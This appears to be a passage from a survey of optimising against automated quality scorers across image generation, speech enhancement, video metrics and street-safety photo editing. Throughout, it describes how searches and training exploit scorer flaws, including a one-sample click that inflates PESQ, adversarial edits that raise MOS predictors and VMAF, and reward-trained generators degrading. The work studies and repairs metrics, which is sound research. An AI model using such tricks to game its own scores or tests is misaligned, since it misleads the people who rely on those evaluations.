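| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

ImageReward was the best scorer for colour, shape and texture, but it barely improved position. LLaVA-OneVision, a larger image-and-text model, raised the position score from 0.26 to 0.36 with a search of the same size. A search of that size could therefore find better-arranged pictures, but ImageReward mostly failed to pick them out. This fits Su and colleagues' test of object positions, in which ImageReward performed near chance. If a scorer makes errors that large about a property, searching more candidates will hardly improve that property.

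Selecting by the aesthetic predictor gave worse texture and position than taking a single picture at random. The loss on texture looks robust, because Ma and colleagues also found it with a different generator and 64 candidates. However, position improved slightly in their test.

When the scorer does respond to the intended property, the gains are hard to dismiss. On GenEval, a second test of factual accuracy, beam search raised the overall score from 0.67 to 0.83 and the score for counting objects from 0.60 to 0.85. Software again scored the images, but checking whether a picture shows six keys depends much less on taste than rating its beauty.

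### Following the scorer's gradient

Best-of-N can only return pictures that the generator makes from randomly drawn noise, but gradient search can reach noise patterns that random drawing would almost never produce.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to four pictures in a search that used an earlier method, direct noise optimisation. The scorer was PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on users' choices between pairs of generated pictures.

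| Steps | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.81 | 23.46 | 22.53 | 22.85 |
| 5 | 23.63 | 24.97 | 25.26 | 24.34 |
| 10 | 23.82 | 25.54 | 26.05 | 25.36 |
| 15 | 23.82 | 24.43 | 25.69 | 25.49 |
| 20 | 23.96 | 25.10 | 26.07 | 25.92 |
| 25 | 24.22 | 25.56 | 25.88 | 26.54 |
| 30 | 25.07 | 26.83 | 25.57 | 26.64 |

The average score rose from 22.7 to 26.0, with more than half of the gain in the first five steps. The rise was uneven, and picture 3 ended below its peak. Meanwhile, according to Ye and colleagues, unnatural noise spread through the textured areas until the pictures collapsed. They judged this themselves from four examples, without raters, and use it to argue against a rival of their own method. Still, the four pictures gained an average of 3.4 points in 30 steps, compared with 2.6 for the best of 200 pictures from the same generator in their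 main test, which used other prompts.

One explanation is that scorers are oversensitive to high-frequency detail, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next, such as grain. Adjusting the grain raises the score faster than changing low-frequency content, meaning the layout and broad areas of colour, so a search that follows the steepest direction soon fills the picture with grain.

Other results in the same paper complicate this account. Ye and colleagues changed the starting noise by equal amounts in eight frequency bands and found that finer changes had less effect on the finished picture. They derive an approximate law for it:

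effect ∝ frequency^(−b/2)

Here b describes how quickly detail weakens as it gets finer in the generator's compressed form of a picture. It was measured at about 1.29 for SDXL, so a change in the noise that is eight times finer has only about a quarter of the effect. A search without gradients, limited to 200 pictures, reached an aesthetic score of 5.84 when it changed only the fine part of the noise and 6.49 when it changed only the coarse part.

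So if a search uses only scores, changing the fine noise is a poor way to raise them. A gradient search may be different because it can combine thousands of tiny changes that each help a little, and the law holds only for small changes. A direct test would be to freeze the fine noise, run the same gradient search, and see whether the pictures still break down.

Ye and colleagues' method searches only the coarse part of the noise, which makes up 1 in every 256 of its values. With 200 pictures from SDXL, it reached higher scores than best-of-200 on all five scorers tested. Restricting the range of edits can therefore make a search more effective at raising the score.

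### Editing a given picture

The experiments so far started from noise or a prompt, and nothing obliged the result to resemble an existing picture. An edit has to keep the source recognisable. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, write this requirement into the target of the search. For a source s, an edited version y should occur with a probability proportional to

p(y)^c × exp(w × f(y) − a × ‖y − s‖² / 2)

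where f(y) is the score and p(y) is how plausible the picture is according to a pretrained generator. The weight w sets the search strength, a penalises distance from the source, and c sets how much plausibility counts. The method trains a small network for each picture to produce edits that fit this target.

The formula shows that search strength and the range of edits are linked. Suppose c is zero and the score rises at a constant rate g as the edit moves away from the source. The most probable edit is then at a distance of w × g / a from the source. Doubling the weight on the score doubles this distance, and so does halving the penalty.

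In one example, the search used CLIPScore to find an edit that would add sunglasses. It raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. When Zhou and colleagues used a different source of guidance, the sunglasses were plainly visible but the CLIPScore was only 0.271, so choosing between the two edits by score would have selected the one without sunglasses.

These values are on CLIP's original scale. Ma and colleagues multiply theirs by 2.5, which would give the failed edit a score of 0.89. The pictures they selected by CLIPScore from 96 candidates averaged 0.82. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but a picture without the requested object should not score above that average.

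That score was not unusual for this method, either. When Zhou and colleagues maximised CLIPScore in 300 edits of faces, the average was 0.354. They don't report how many of those faces ended up with the requested feature, and we can't infer that number from the average score.

The guidance that did produce sunglasses comes from the generator. The method adds noise to the current edit, and the generator then makes two predictions, one from a description of the source and one from a description of the desired result. The difference between them shows which way to change the picture. The researchers tested this on one photograph of a puppy and judged the results by eye. Little added noise tended to give small local blemishes and no sunglasses. Heavier noise, which hides everything except broad shapes, gave a clear pair, although the heaviest setting gave a weaker result in one of two runs.

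In their main comparison of seven editing methods, Zhou and colleagues used held-out scorers, which played no part in the search. One task was to give a picture the style of another. The score compared texture statistics computed by CLIP, and their method matched these best, with a difference of 4.97 against 6.92 for the runner-up. Its edits also ranked first on a second CLIP-based measure, but agreement between two scorers built on the same network is weak support for an edit. On a measure based on DINO, which was not part of the score, they ranked sixth.

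They also varied search strength directly, with ImageReward as the score. At moderate weights, further rounds of search raised ImageReward, while three held-out scores stayed high or recovered in later rounds. At the largest weight, ImageReward ended only slightly higher than at the moderate weights, but all three held-out scores fell over the rounds.

Whether more rounds helped or hurt therefore depended on the weight. The plausibility term was switched off throughout, so only the distance penalty limited the edits. Each curve averages three pictures from a single run, which is enough to show that both patterns occur but not which weight is safe for other pictures. No people judged these edits.

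### Training the generator on a score

Training changes the generator itself, so many small steps can move it far from its starting point, as in the reinforcement learning experiments on language models.

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice with the same settings, once to raise its score from HPSv3 and once to raise its score from DiT-Reward. They built DiT-Reward from a copy of the generator. Both scorers were trained on the same mix of human preferences and were about equally accurate, matching people's choices on 76.9% and 77.6% of pairs in the most recent benchmark. Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded pictures made from 2,048 prompts.

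In the DiT-Reward run, the generator's average score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. DiT-Reward uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so a gain of 6 predicts that more than 99% of people would prefer the new pictures to the old ones. GPT-5's outside grades rose only slightly, from 7.29 before training to an average of 7.41 across 18 saved versions of the generator. They peaked and then declined while the score was still rising.

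The HPSv3 run did worse than the DiT-Reward run. GPT-5's grades for it averaged 7.18, below the untrained generator's average, while Gemini's averaged 6.61, slightly above the untrained generator's 6.53. These averages include both good early versions and degraded late ones, so stopping training at the right point could give a better result than they suggest. Both graders scored the DiT-Reward version higher at all 18 checkpoints.

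Yang and colleagues saw damage in both runs by about step 1,020, even though the training penalised departures from the original generator. Faces and objects had become rigid and turned to face the viewer, invented details had piled up, and pictures for different prompts had converged on the same favoured styles. Earlier in training, the DiT-Reward version had produced richer detail and more realistic portraits than the original generator.

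The two runs also failed in different ways. The HPSv3 run raised saturation and contrast, sometimes until colours looked implausible and shapes were distorted. The DiT-Reward run preserved overall structure better, but its pictures could have muted colours, stray faces and a weaker match to the prompt. Because both scorers used the same preference data, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying networks. They suggest that a scorer built from an image generator is better at judging whether objects are coherent, while HPSv3, which is built on a model that takes both images and text, is better at judging whether a picture follows the prompt. The grades fit this explanation, since HPSv3 kept a modest lead on prompt match, mainly late in training.

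## Signal changes that raise a quality score and sound or look worse

Engineers often train speech enhancement software, which removes noise from recordings, to raise a quality score. When several groups played the results to listeners, some recordings with excellent scores sounded worse than the noisy originals, because training had exploited a flaw in how the scorer processes sound.

### How PESQ compares two recordings

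The usual score is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which the International Telecommunication Union standardised in 2001 for telephone systems. PESQ is an engineered perceptual metric, meaning that its designers specified each processing step themselves instead of training a network on ratings. It compares a processed recording with a clean recording of the same speech, the reference, in five steps:

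1. It brings both recordings to the same level.
2. It lines them up in time.
3. It converts each one into a pattern of frequencies over time, adjusted to model human hearing.
4. It measures the differences between the two patterns, known as disturbances.
5. It combines the disturbances across frequency and time and converts the result into a predicted opinion score, with a maximum of about 4.5.

A newer metric, POLQA, replaced PESQ as the standard in 2011, but enhancement researchers still mostly report PESQ. Engineers cannot train a network on PESQ directly because some of its steps have no usable gradient. Some engineers use a slightly modified version that has gradients. Others, in MetricGAN-type systems, train a second network to imitate PESQ and use that network's gradient.

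### Training on an imitation of PESQ

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ. They then froze it and trained an enhancement network to raise the predicted score. True PESQ rose for the first few training steps, then fell while the predicted score kept rising. Fu and colleagues attribute this to Quality-Net's training data, which contained no speech from the updated enhancement network.

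*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by retraining the imitation in every round. The enhancement network produces new recordings, software computes their true PESQ, the imitation learns those scores, and the enhancement network then trains against the updated imitation. On test recordings this gave an average PESQ of 2.13, against 2.03 for the same network with conventional training. An improved version, *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), reached 3.15 on another test set, the best result at the time. Retraining keeps the imitation close to PESQ but cannot correct PESQ's own errors.

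In both 2019 studies, listeners significantly preferred the networks trained for PESQ to those with conventional training. Fifteen listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings per test. Optimising PESQ can therefore improve quality as people hear it. The limits on what the networks could change probably helped. Both enhancement networks could only turn down parts of the noisy recording, by multiplying each frequency at each moment by a number between 0 and 1, so they could not add a tone or a click.

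### The PESQetarian

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) used a network that could add sound as well as remove it. They trained one version to minimise the squared difference from clean speech and another, which they named the PESQetarian, to maximise the modified PESQ alone.

| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | DNSMOS | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
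| Trained on squared difference | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

SI-SDR compares the energy of the speech with the energy of everything that differs from the clean recording. At −19.8 dB, the differences have about 95 times as much energy as the speech. DNSMOS is a network that predicts listeners' ratings without using the clean recording. The last column gives a speech recogniser's errors.

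The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten samples of each version from 0 to 100, they gave it the lowest ratings, below even the untreated noisy recordings. It had added high-pitched artefacts, and the speech was unpleasant to listen to. The speech recogniser made hardly more errors on its output than on the noisy recordings, so the words largely survived.

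### A single click

To expose more flaws, the group trained a third version to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible. This version inserted a loud click at the start of each recording. They then produced a click without any network by replacing the first sample of every noisy recording with the value 666 and leaving the rest, noise included, unchanged. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

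The click raises the score because of the level alignment in PESQ's first step. PESQ measures a recording's power by adding up the squares of its samples, so one enormous sample can outweigh all the others. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a root-mean-square size of 0.05, so that their squares add up to 120. A click of 666 adds about 444,000, which makes the measured power about 3,700 times as high. Ignoring the filters that PESQ applies first, level alignment would then turn the whole recording down by a factor of about 60. This shrinks the noise along with the speech, so the later steps severely underestimate the disturbance.

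PESQ also doesn't detect the click itself, because it cuts the recording into short frames and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero before any differences are measured.

Optimising recordings directly can also reveal flaws in the score. De Oliveira and colleagues took six noisy recordings and adjusted nearly every sample over 25,000 steps to raise the modified PESQ. They kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out the click.

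| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 8.49 | 0.54 |
| Intelligibility (ESTOI, from 0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DNSMOS | 2.63 | 2.08 |

In informal listening, the group heard distortion and louder noise. For some recordings, the true PESQ score eventually fell while the modified version's score was still improving, so by then the search was exploiting small differences between the two programs.

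PESQ gives its highest score to a perfect copy of the clean recording. The optimiser could have produced such a copy, except at the fixed samples, but it produced distorted recordings instead. A metric can therefore give the best recording the highest score and still lead a search to a bad one.

### PESQ as one part of the training loss

Engineers rarely train for PESQ alone and usually combine it with a measure of distance from clean speech, which should prevent the worst distortions. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, using SB-SGMSE+, a diffusion-based enhancement model that its developers had trained with three different weights on PESQ.

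| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | Distill-MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 3.78 |
| High | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 3.73 |

Distill-MOS is another network that predicts ratings without a reference. The large fall in SI-SDR does not prove that the speech sounds worse, because SI-SDR penalises any departure from the reference, audible or not. POLQA even improved slightly at the medium weight.

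Twelve audio experts therefore compared recordings in a sound-proofed booth. Each judged 56 pairs, eight of which were practice or attention checks. They generally preferred the models without PESQ, and the preference was statistically significant. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the SB-SGMSE+ comparisons gave strengths of 0.534 for no PESQ, 0.371 for the medium weight and 0.095 for the high weight. A version's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both versions' strengths, so the version without PESQ should win 59% of comparisons with the medium weight and 85% with the high weight. On the scale used earlier, the real gain from no PESQ to the high weight was about −1.7, while PESQ rose by 0.82.

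The harm was clearest on unfamiliar recordings. On test recordings similar to the training data, listeners chose the versions with no PESQ weight and medium PESQ weight about equally often. On a harder collection with different speech and noise, the models without PESQ had win rates about 15 percentage points higher.

A second model, SEMamba, used a MetricGAN-style imitation of PESQ in training. Adding the imitation raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on the familiar recordings but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on the unfamiliar ones, even though PESQ was the training target. Listeners preferred SEMamba without the imitation (p = 0.030). A result at least this strong would occur about three times in 100 if listeners had no preference, so this is modest evidence compared with their clear rejection of the high PESQ weight.

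Many teams would have missed the problem because they report PESQ with three composite scores that are partly calculated from it. The composite for overall quality rose from 3.53 to 4.33 at the high weight, but this adds little independent evidence, because de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounts for 91% of the variance in that composite.

### Scorers trained on listeners' ratings

Neural networks trained on listeners' ratings have problems similar to PESQ's. This suggests that PESQ's flaws may not arise only because it was designed for telephone networks and is now used for other tasks.

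In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024) trained a scorer whose predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with human ratings on three test sets. They then trained an enhancement network with varying weight on that score. With all the weight on the score, the output no longer resembled the input, yet it received 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for real clean speech.

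The score was still 0.77 when training gave equal weight to the scorer and the distance from clean speech. Sixteen listeners rated this version 3.63 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.42 for the version trained without the scorer and 3.67 for the noisy recordings. The network had learned to insert a short speech-like sound into the silence that often opens these recordings, and listeners seem to have heard it as background noise. The test was small, with three recordings per version. A version with even more weight on the scorer was rated 3.94, so the harm did not grow steadily with the weight.

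In the CHiME-7 competition, a system tuned to raise its DNSMOS score got the highest overall score on real recordings, 3.56, against 2.84 for the unprocessed input. But Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024) report in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* that 32 listeners rated it the worst of the four systems they heard, and worse than the unprocessed input. DNSMOS also gave pure white noise an overall score of 2.22, so it can be far off on sounds unlike its training data.

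All these studies trained an enhancement network. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, instead edited finished recordings, which is closer to searching for a single best edit. They added a small signal to each recording produced by seven enhancement systems, and adjusted that signal over 500 steps to raise the average score from four scorers. A penalty kept the result close to the original.

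All four scores rose for every system. At the gentler setting, DNSMOS rose by 0.24 to 0.52 and NISQA by more than 1 point. Distill-MOS, a held-out scorer, changed by at most 0.03. In a listening test with 11 people and ten utterances, the three edited versions scored 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than their originals on a 100-point scale, but none of these differences was significant. Based on the data, changes of more than 1.8, 4.3 and 2.2 points for the three versions were unlikely. Two different enhancement systems in the same test were 8.5 points apart, so the edits made little or no audible difference.

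At the stronger setting, the signal changes moved a basic system from 13th to 6th of 24 on the public test set. In the actual competition, sixth place was enough to reach the listening stage.

### Why small changes can move a score so far

Ochiai and colleagues turned the recordings into adversarial examples by adding small signals that made the scores wrong but caused little or no audible change.

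A recording contains a great many numbers, and tiny changes to each can add up. For small changes, the score changes by approximately

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the change to sample i and wᵢ is the score's sensitivity to that sample. Suppose that every sensitivity has the same size w, some positive and some negative, and that every sample moves up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is √n × ε × w. If each sample moves in the direction that raises the score, nothing cancels and the total is n × ε × w, which is √n times as large. For a three-second recording with 48,000 samples, the chosen change is about 220 times as effective as random noise of the same size. For a greyscale video frame with two million pixels, the ratio is about 1,400.

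Real sensitivities vary from sample to sample, and the approximation fails for larger changes. But the approximation explains how a scorer can respond sensibly to ordinary noise and still be easy to exploit. Training also does little to reduce the scorer's sensitivity to patterns that never occur in the training data, and a gradient search can find those patterns.

In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) tested UTMOS, a popular scorer for synthetic speech. When they added random noise to clean recordings, the score fell from 4.30 to 2.51, in line with the average rating from 14 listeners, which fell from 4.46 to 2.01. They then searched for changes that would damage clean speech while keeping its UTMOS score high. In one run, the first step filled the recording with strong white noise, and the score dropped sharply. Further small adjustments to that noise brought the score back up, although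 the recording was still badly degraded as measured by PESQ. Huang and Toda checked these recordings by ear but did not include them in the formal listening test.

Limiting how sharply a scorer's output can change does not necessarily prevent the score from rising as quality falls. Fu and colleagues built Quality-Net so that its scores for two inputs could differ by no more than the total distance between them. But thousands of tiny changes can add up to a considerable distance, and the enhancement network still raised the score without a matching improvement in quality.

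### Images and video

Pictures have even more values to adjust, and researchers have attacked many image quality scorers. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, tested attacks on 15 scorers that need no reference picture. Vulnerability varied a good deal, and some scorers resisted well. *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack that works without the scorer's gradient or any other access to its internals. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) cites an attack that adds the same fixed pattern to every picture, so it needs no new search for each one.

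The best-studied video metric is Netflix's VMAF, which compares a processed video with the original. It combines a few engineered measurements, such as how much detail survives, using a small model trained on viewers' ratings. Good video typically scores between 85 and 95. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (*Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, 2025) followed VMAF's gradient and raised the score by up to 10 points while changing each pixel by at most 1 unit on a scale of 0 to 255. The change was barely visible and mostly sharpened edges, which is known to raise VMAF. They also started from random noise and searched for a picture that would score 100 when compared with the original. The result was a poor copy of the original.

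Ordinary photo filters can do something similar. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) raised VMAF from 68 to 74 on one video by adjusting its contrast, while a simpler similarity measure fell from 0.88 to 0.86. They did not ask viewers to compare the videos. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tuned several filters to raise VMAF as far as possible and had 114 people compare the results. The filters raised VMAF by 46% on average across the videos in the viewing test, but viewers preferred the original to a filtered version in 58.3% of direct comparisons, a real gain of about −0.34.

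Viewers did, however, give one filter the highest ratings of all, above the original. It was a tone-mapping method, which redistributes brightness across the picture. Whether this counts as success depends on the intended property. Someone enhancing holiday videos may want this change, but engineers comparing video compression methods want the result to match the original, even if a change would make the picture look better.

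### Repairing the metric

De Oliveira and colleagues fixed PESQ's sensitivity to the click by replacing the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One huge value among 48,000 hardly affects that percentile. The modified PESQ was practically immune to the click, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with those of standard PESQ.

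The repair prevents neither of the other two ways of raising the score. The PESQetarian had reached 3.82 by adding high-pitched artefacts, and the direct search had reached 3.76 with the click ruled out. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a network can still find other loopholes.

As a broader fix, Netflix released a version of VMAF called NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which is meant to stop sharpening and similar filters from raising the score. Siniukov's group still raised NEG scores by up to 23.6%, but the average gain was 5.9%, far below what they achieved with ordinary VMAF.

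Stronger optimisation did more damage. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) retrained the decoders of three image compression systems to raise NEG. In one system, the score rose from 79.8 to 85.1, but the mean squared error grew about 59-fold and horizontal lines appeared across the picture. The other two systems produced fine checkerboard patterns, similar to the grain in the noise-search experiments. The group judged the pictures themselves, without a formal viewing test. When they gave NEG 80% of the weight and split the rest between two simple measures of similarity, the first system kept about two-fifths of the score gain and its mean squared error grew by only about 11%.

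Engineers can collect successful attacks on a learned scorer and retrain it to score them lower. Alavi and Williamson (2026) tested this idea in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* They trained attackers to alter a recording's compressed representation and counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. Across five attackers per scorer, the average success rate was 90% for NISQA, 21% for a scorer called SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. These attackers saw only the scores and made mild changes, so UTMOS's low figure is compatible with Huang and Toda's success using its gradient.

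Alavi and Williamson then retrained SSL-MOS over three rounds. New attackers of the same kind succeeded on 23% of recordings before retraining, 2% after the second round and 14% after the third. Results varied so much between attackers that the overall improvement is uncertain. When the attacker worked through a different compression system, its success rate rose from 7% to 13–16%. An attack that followed the scorer's gradient succeeded almost every time, both before and after retraining. Retraining on random changes of the same size, without any attacker, did about as well as the full procedure.

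The repair also made the scorer less accurate on unfamiliar speech. Its average rank correlation with human ratings on 12 other test sets fell from 0.73 to 0.64. A version trained against three kinds of attack at once was more resistant, but the gradient attack still succeeded 84% of the time and the correlation fell to 0.55. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a scorer trained to mark down altered recordings starts to mark down recordings that are merely noisy.

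A repaired scorer may still be the safer choice for training. Training a small enhancement network to raise the original SSL-MOS score lowered PESQ by 0.23 on average, while training with the repaired scorer lowered it by only 0.03. Results varied widely across the three training runs for each scorer. SI-SDR fell by about 6 dB in both cases, and no listeners compared the recordings.

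## Cues that predict a judgement without causing it

A realistic, plainly visible edit can raise the score without a matching gain in the intended property. For example, if software adds shrubs to a photograph of a shabby street, the scorer may overrate the result because greenery was correlated with high safety ratings in its training photographs. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Predicting a rating and predicting a change

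A scorer learns to predict h(x), the human judgement of a photograph as it stands, but someone choosing an edit needs the real gain, h(e(x)) − h(x). A small diagram shows how the two can differ. Each arrow means "affects":

greenery ← wealthy district → upkeep → safety rating

Wealthy districts tend to have more trees and also better-kept buildings. Suppose people judge safety only by the upkeep. Green streets still get higher safety ratings on average, so greenery is a useful predictor. But adding a tree to a photograph of a neglected street doesn't repair the buildings, so the rating stays the same. If people also respond to the trees themselves, the diagram needs another arrow, directly from greenery to the rating, and how well the edit works depends on the strength of that direct effect.

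When raters judge upkeep, a scorer that relies partly on greenery lowers its accuracy very little on ordinary data. Suppose greenery and upkeep both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across streets, and the rating equals upkeep. A scorer that gives each a weight of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.975 with the ratings. Yet an edit that adds one standard deviation of greenery and leaves upkeep unchanged raises the score by 0.5 without improving the rating. The raters saw only the photograph, so whatever influenced them is in the picture, and a good enough network would learn to use upkeep if it had enough varied photographs. But these would have to include many neglected streets with lush planting, which are rare.

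Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this mistake in systems that learn a reward from people's preferences. Non-causal features and noise in the preferences both made it worse. Optimising the mistaken reward led to behaviour unlike the training data, with high predicted reward and low true reward. Place Pulse seems likely to have the same problem, because its street features are correlated and it has few comparisons per image.

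Models that score street safety respond to greenery. *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* (2016) describes a test in which software covered random patches of a photograph with the average pixel value and recorded how the predicted safety changed. Greenery and street-facing windows tended to raise the predicted safety. The test shows which parts of the picture the model uses, but not whether people use them too.

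*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) draws a similar distinction for people who adapt to a decision rule. In its example, a software company favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more also improve. If good engineers merely contribute more often, extra contributions raise applicants' predicted skill without changing their actual skill, which Miller and colleagues call gaming. They prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem.

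They also show that a rule based on a non-causal feature can still do some good. In one example, the rule measures only a symptom of quality, but quality improves because it is easier to raise the symptom together with its cause than to raise the symptom alone. An image editor could have a similar accidental benefit if it tidied the pavement whenever someone asked it to add plants.

### Eleven kinds of street repair

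In their April 2026 pilot, Tang and Law describe each edit to a street photograph by a concept (such as graffiti), the part of the scene it applies to (such as a particular wall), a direction (add, remove or repair), and an instruction template that limits what may change. Their list has 12 concepts, covering maintenance, greenery and lighting, signs and shopfronts, and road markings.

The planner, a model that reads images and text, proposes up to five edits to a photograph, each tied to something visible in the scene. It is instructed to propose the smallest plausible change and to leave the weather, the camera and the overall lighting as they are. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, then carries out each proposal from a written instruction, with up to five attempts.

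GPT-5.4 checks the validity of each attempt by comparing it with the original. To pass, the edited picture must show the same place and look realistic, and the change must stay near its target and be recognisably the one requested. The software keeps the first attempt that passes. A network trained on Place Pulse's safety comparisons then scores the original and the edited version from 0 to 10.

The score is not used to choose among the attempts, so the optimizer's curse does not inflate the average score gain. It would if a planner used the results to choose the best one. Tang and Law's poster defines the strongest edit for a scene as the valid one with the largest score shift.

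The pilot used 50 scenes, ten each from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. Of 250 proposed edits, 177 passed the check. All 73 rejected edits failed on plausibility. Of these, 45 also showed no visible change at the target, 25 changed things elsewhere and five looked unrealistic. In one rejected edit, the editor painted a new zebra crossing in the foreground instead of repairing the worn one at the junction. In another, it was supposed to make shop windows more transparent but turned them into black openings.

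The valid edits raised the score by 0.366 on average (95% confidence interval 0.199 to 0.537). The median was only 0.184, and single edits ranged from −3.62 to +3.84. It is hard to believe that one local repair would move people's judgement of a street by more than a third of the scale, particularly downwards. The averages for each kind of edit were:

| Edit | Valid edits | Mean score gain | 95% interval |
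|---|---|---|---|
| Making shopfronts more transparent | 2 | +0.958 | +0.184 to +1.732 |
| Repainting crosswalks | 15 | +0.767 | +0.255 to +1.261 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.650 | +0.241 to +1.070 |
| Repairing facades | 4 | +0.519 | +0.105 to +0.949 |
| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.485 | +0.045 to +0.934 |
| Removing graffiti | 4 | +0.396 | +0.121 to +0.670 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.352 | +0.026 to +0.684 |
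| Removing litter | 25 | +0.296 | −0.128 to +0.743 |
| Repairing lighting | 8 | −0.232 | −0.598 to +0.173 |
| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.245 | −0.952 to +0.446 |
| Removing signs | 5 | −0.631 | −1.294 to −0.151 |

The crosswalk result is the oddest, because Tang and Law define the attribute as the feeling of safety from crime and disorder, and a crosswalk protects pedestrians from cars. They leave open whether the gain reflects a real effect on that feeling or a fault in the scorer. People may take fresh paint as a sign that somebody looks after the street. Clear markings may also be more common in districts that Place Pulse's volunteers judged safer. The website asked the volunteers only which place looked safer, so they may sometimes have been thinking of traffic, in which case the scorer learned a mixture of two kinds of safety.

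Planners prune overgrown trees so that pedestrians can see further and other people can see them. The scorer rated edits that added plants well above the original and edits that pruned trees slightly below it. Tang and Law suspect that it has learned a simple rule, "more green = safer", and gives a lower score for any loss of leaves, whatever the purpose. The interval for pruning includes zero, so the negative average could be chance, but there is no sign of the benefit that the design literature would predict.

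The interval for lighting also includes zero, and it is based on only eight edits, because the editor failed on 70% of the lighting proposals. The poor result may have a simpler explanation. Street-view photographs mostly show daytime, when a working lamp makes little difference, so a scorer trained on them has hardly any data on what lamps do for people after dark.

In *The urban greening paradox*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used paired day and night street images from American and Chinese cities to study how perceived safety changes after dark. Trees and plants were associated with higher perceived safety by day and lower perceived safety at night. The analysis relies on a predictive model, so it may also reflect cues that predict perceived safety without causing it. But if the pattern is right, a scorer trained on daytime images could recommend planting that makes a street feel less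 safe at night, when residents worry most.

Tang and Law suggest that the scorer associates dense commercial signs with an active street. Signs would then be a cue for shops and customers, and an edit that removes the signs leaves the shops in place. People might make the same association when they look at the edited photograph, but we can't determine from the scores whether they do.

The average score gain also varied by city, from 0.742 in Santiago and 0.704 in San Francisco to −0.012 in Singapore and −0.136 in Abuja. One scorer rated all five cities and took no account of who lives there, so the differences must come from the photographs, the mix of edits, or how the scorer handles each city's streets, not from how much residents care about such repairs.

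Tang and Law had not yet collected human judgements, and they describe the score gains as a way to decide which edits to show people first. For the real test, they propose a randomised study in which people choose between two versions of a scene. They argue that, for simple changes such as removing graffiti, the direction and relative size of a score gain are informative because the scorer learned from a very large number of human choices. But the Place Pulse volunteers who made those choices never compared the same street with and without its graffiti.

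### Greenery can be a real cause too

Greenery can still make a place look safer. Jiang, Mak and colleagues (2018), in *From Broken Windows to Perceived Routine Activities*, edited photographs of five Hong Kong alleys by hand and asked 218 people to rate how safe each version looked, from 1 to 5. The unedited alleys averaged 2.42. Removing litter, dirt and graffiti raised the average to 2.90, and adding plants to the cleaned alleys raised it to an average of 3.29.

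So greenery itself added about 0.39 points on top of cleaning, though the type of planting mattered. Alleys with orderly, geometric plants on the walls and ground scored 3.46, compared with 3.23 for natural-looking ones. Adding natural-looking ground plants to an alley that already had a natural-looking green wall made no significant difference. A scorer that follows the rule "more green means safer" would miss both of these results.

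Giving the alley a use had the largest effect. Versions with a café, a small park or a shop scored between 3.89 and 4.25. Tang and Law's list has no edits of this kind because it leaves out structural changes that the editor could not make from a written instruction. A search over that list could therefore miss the edits that work best for people.

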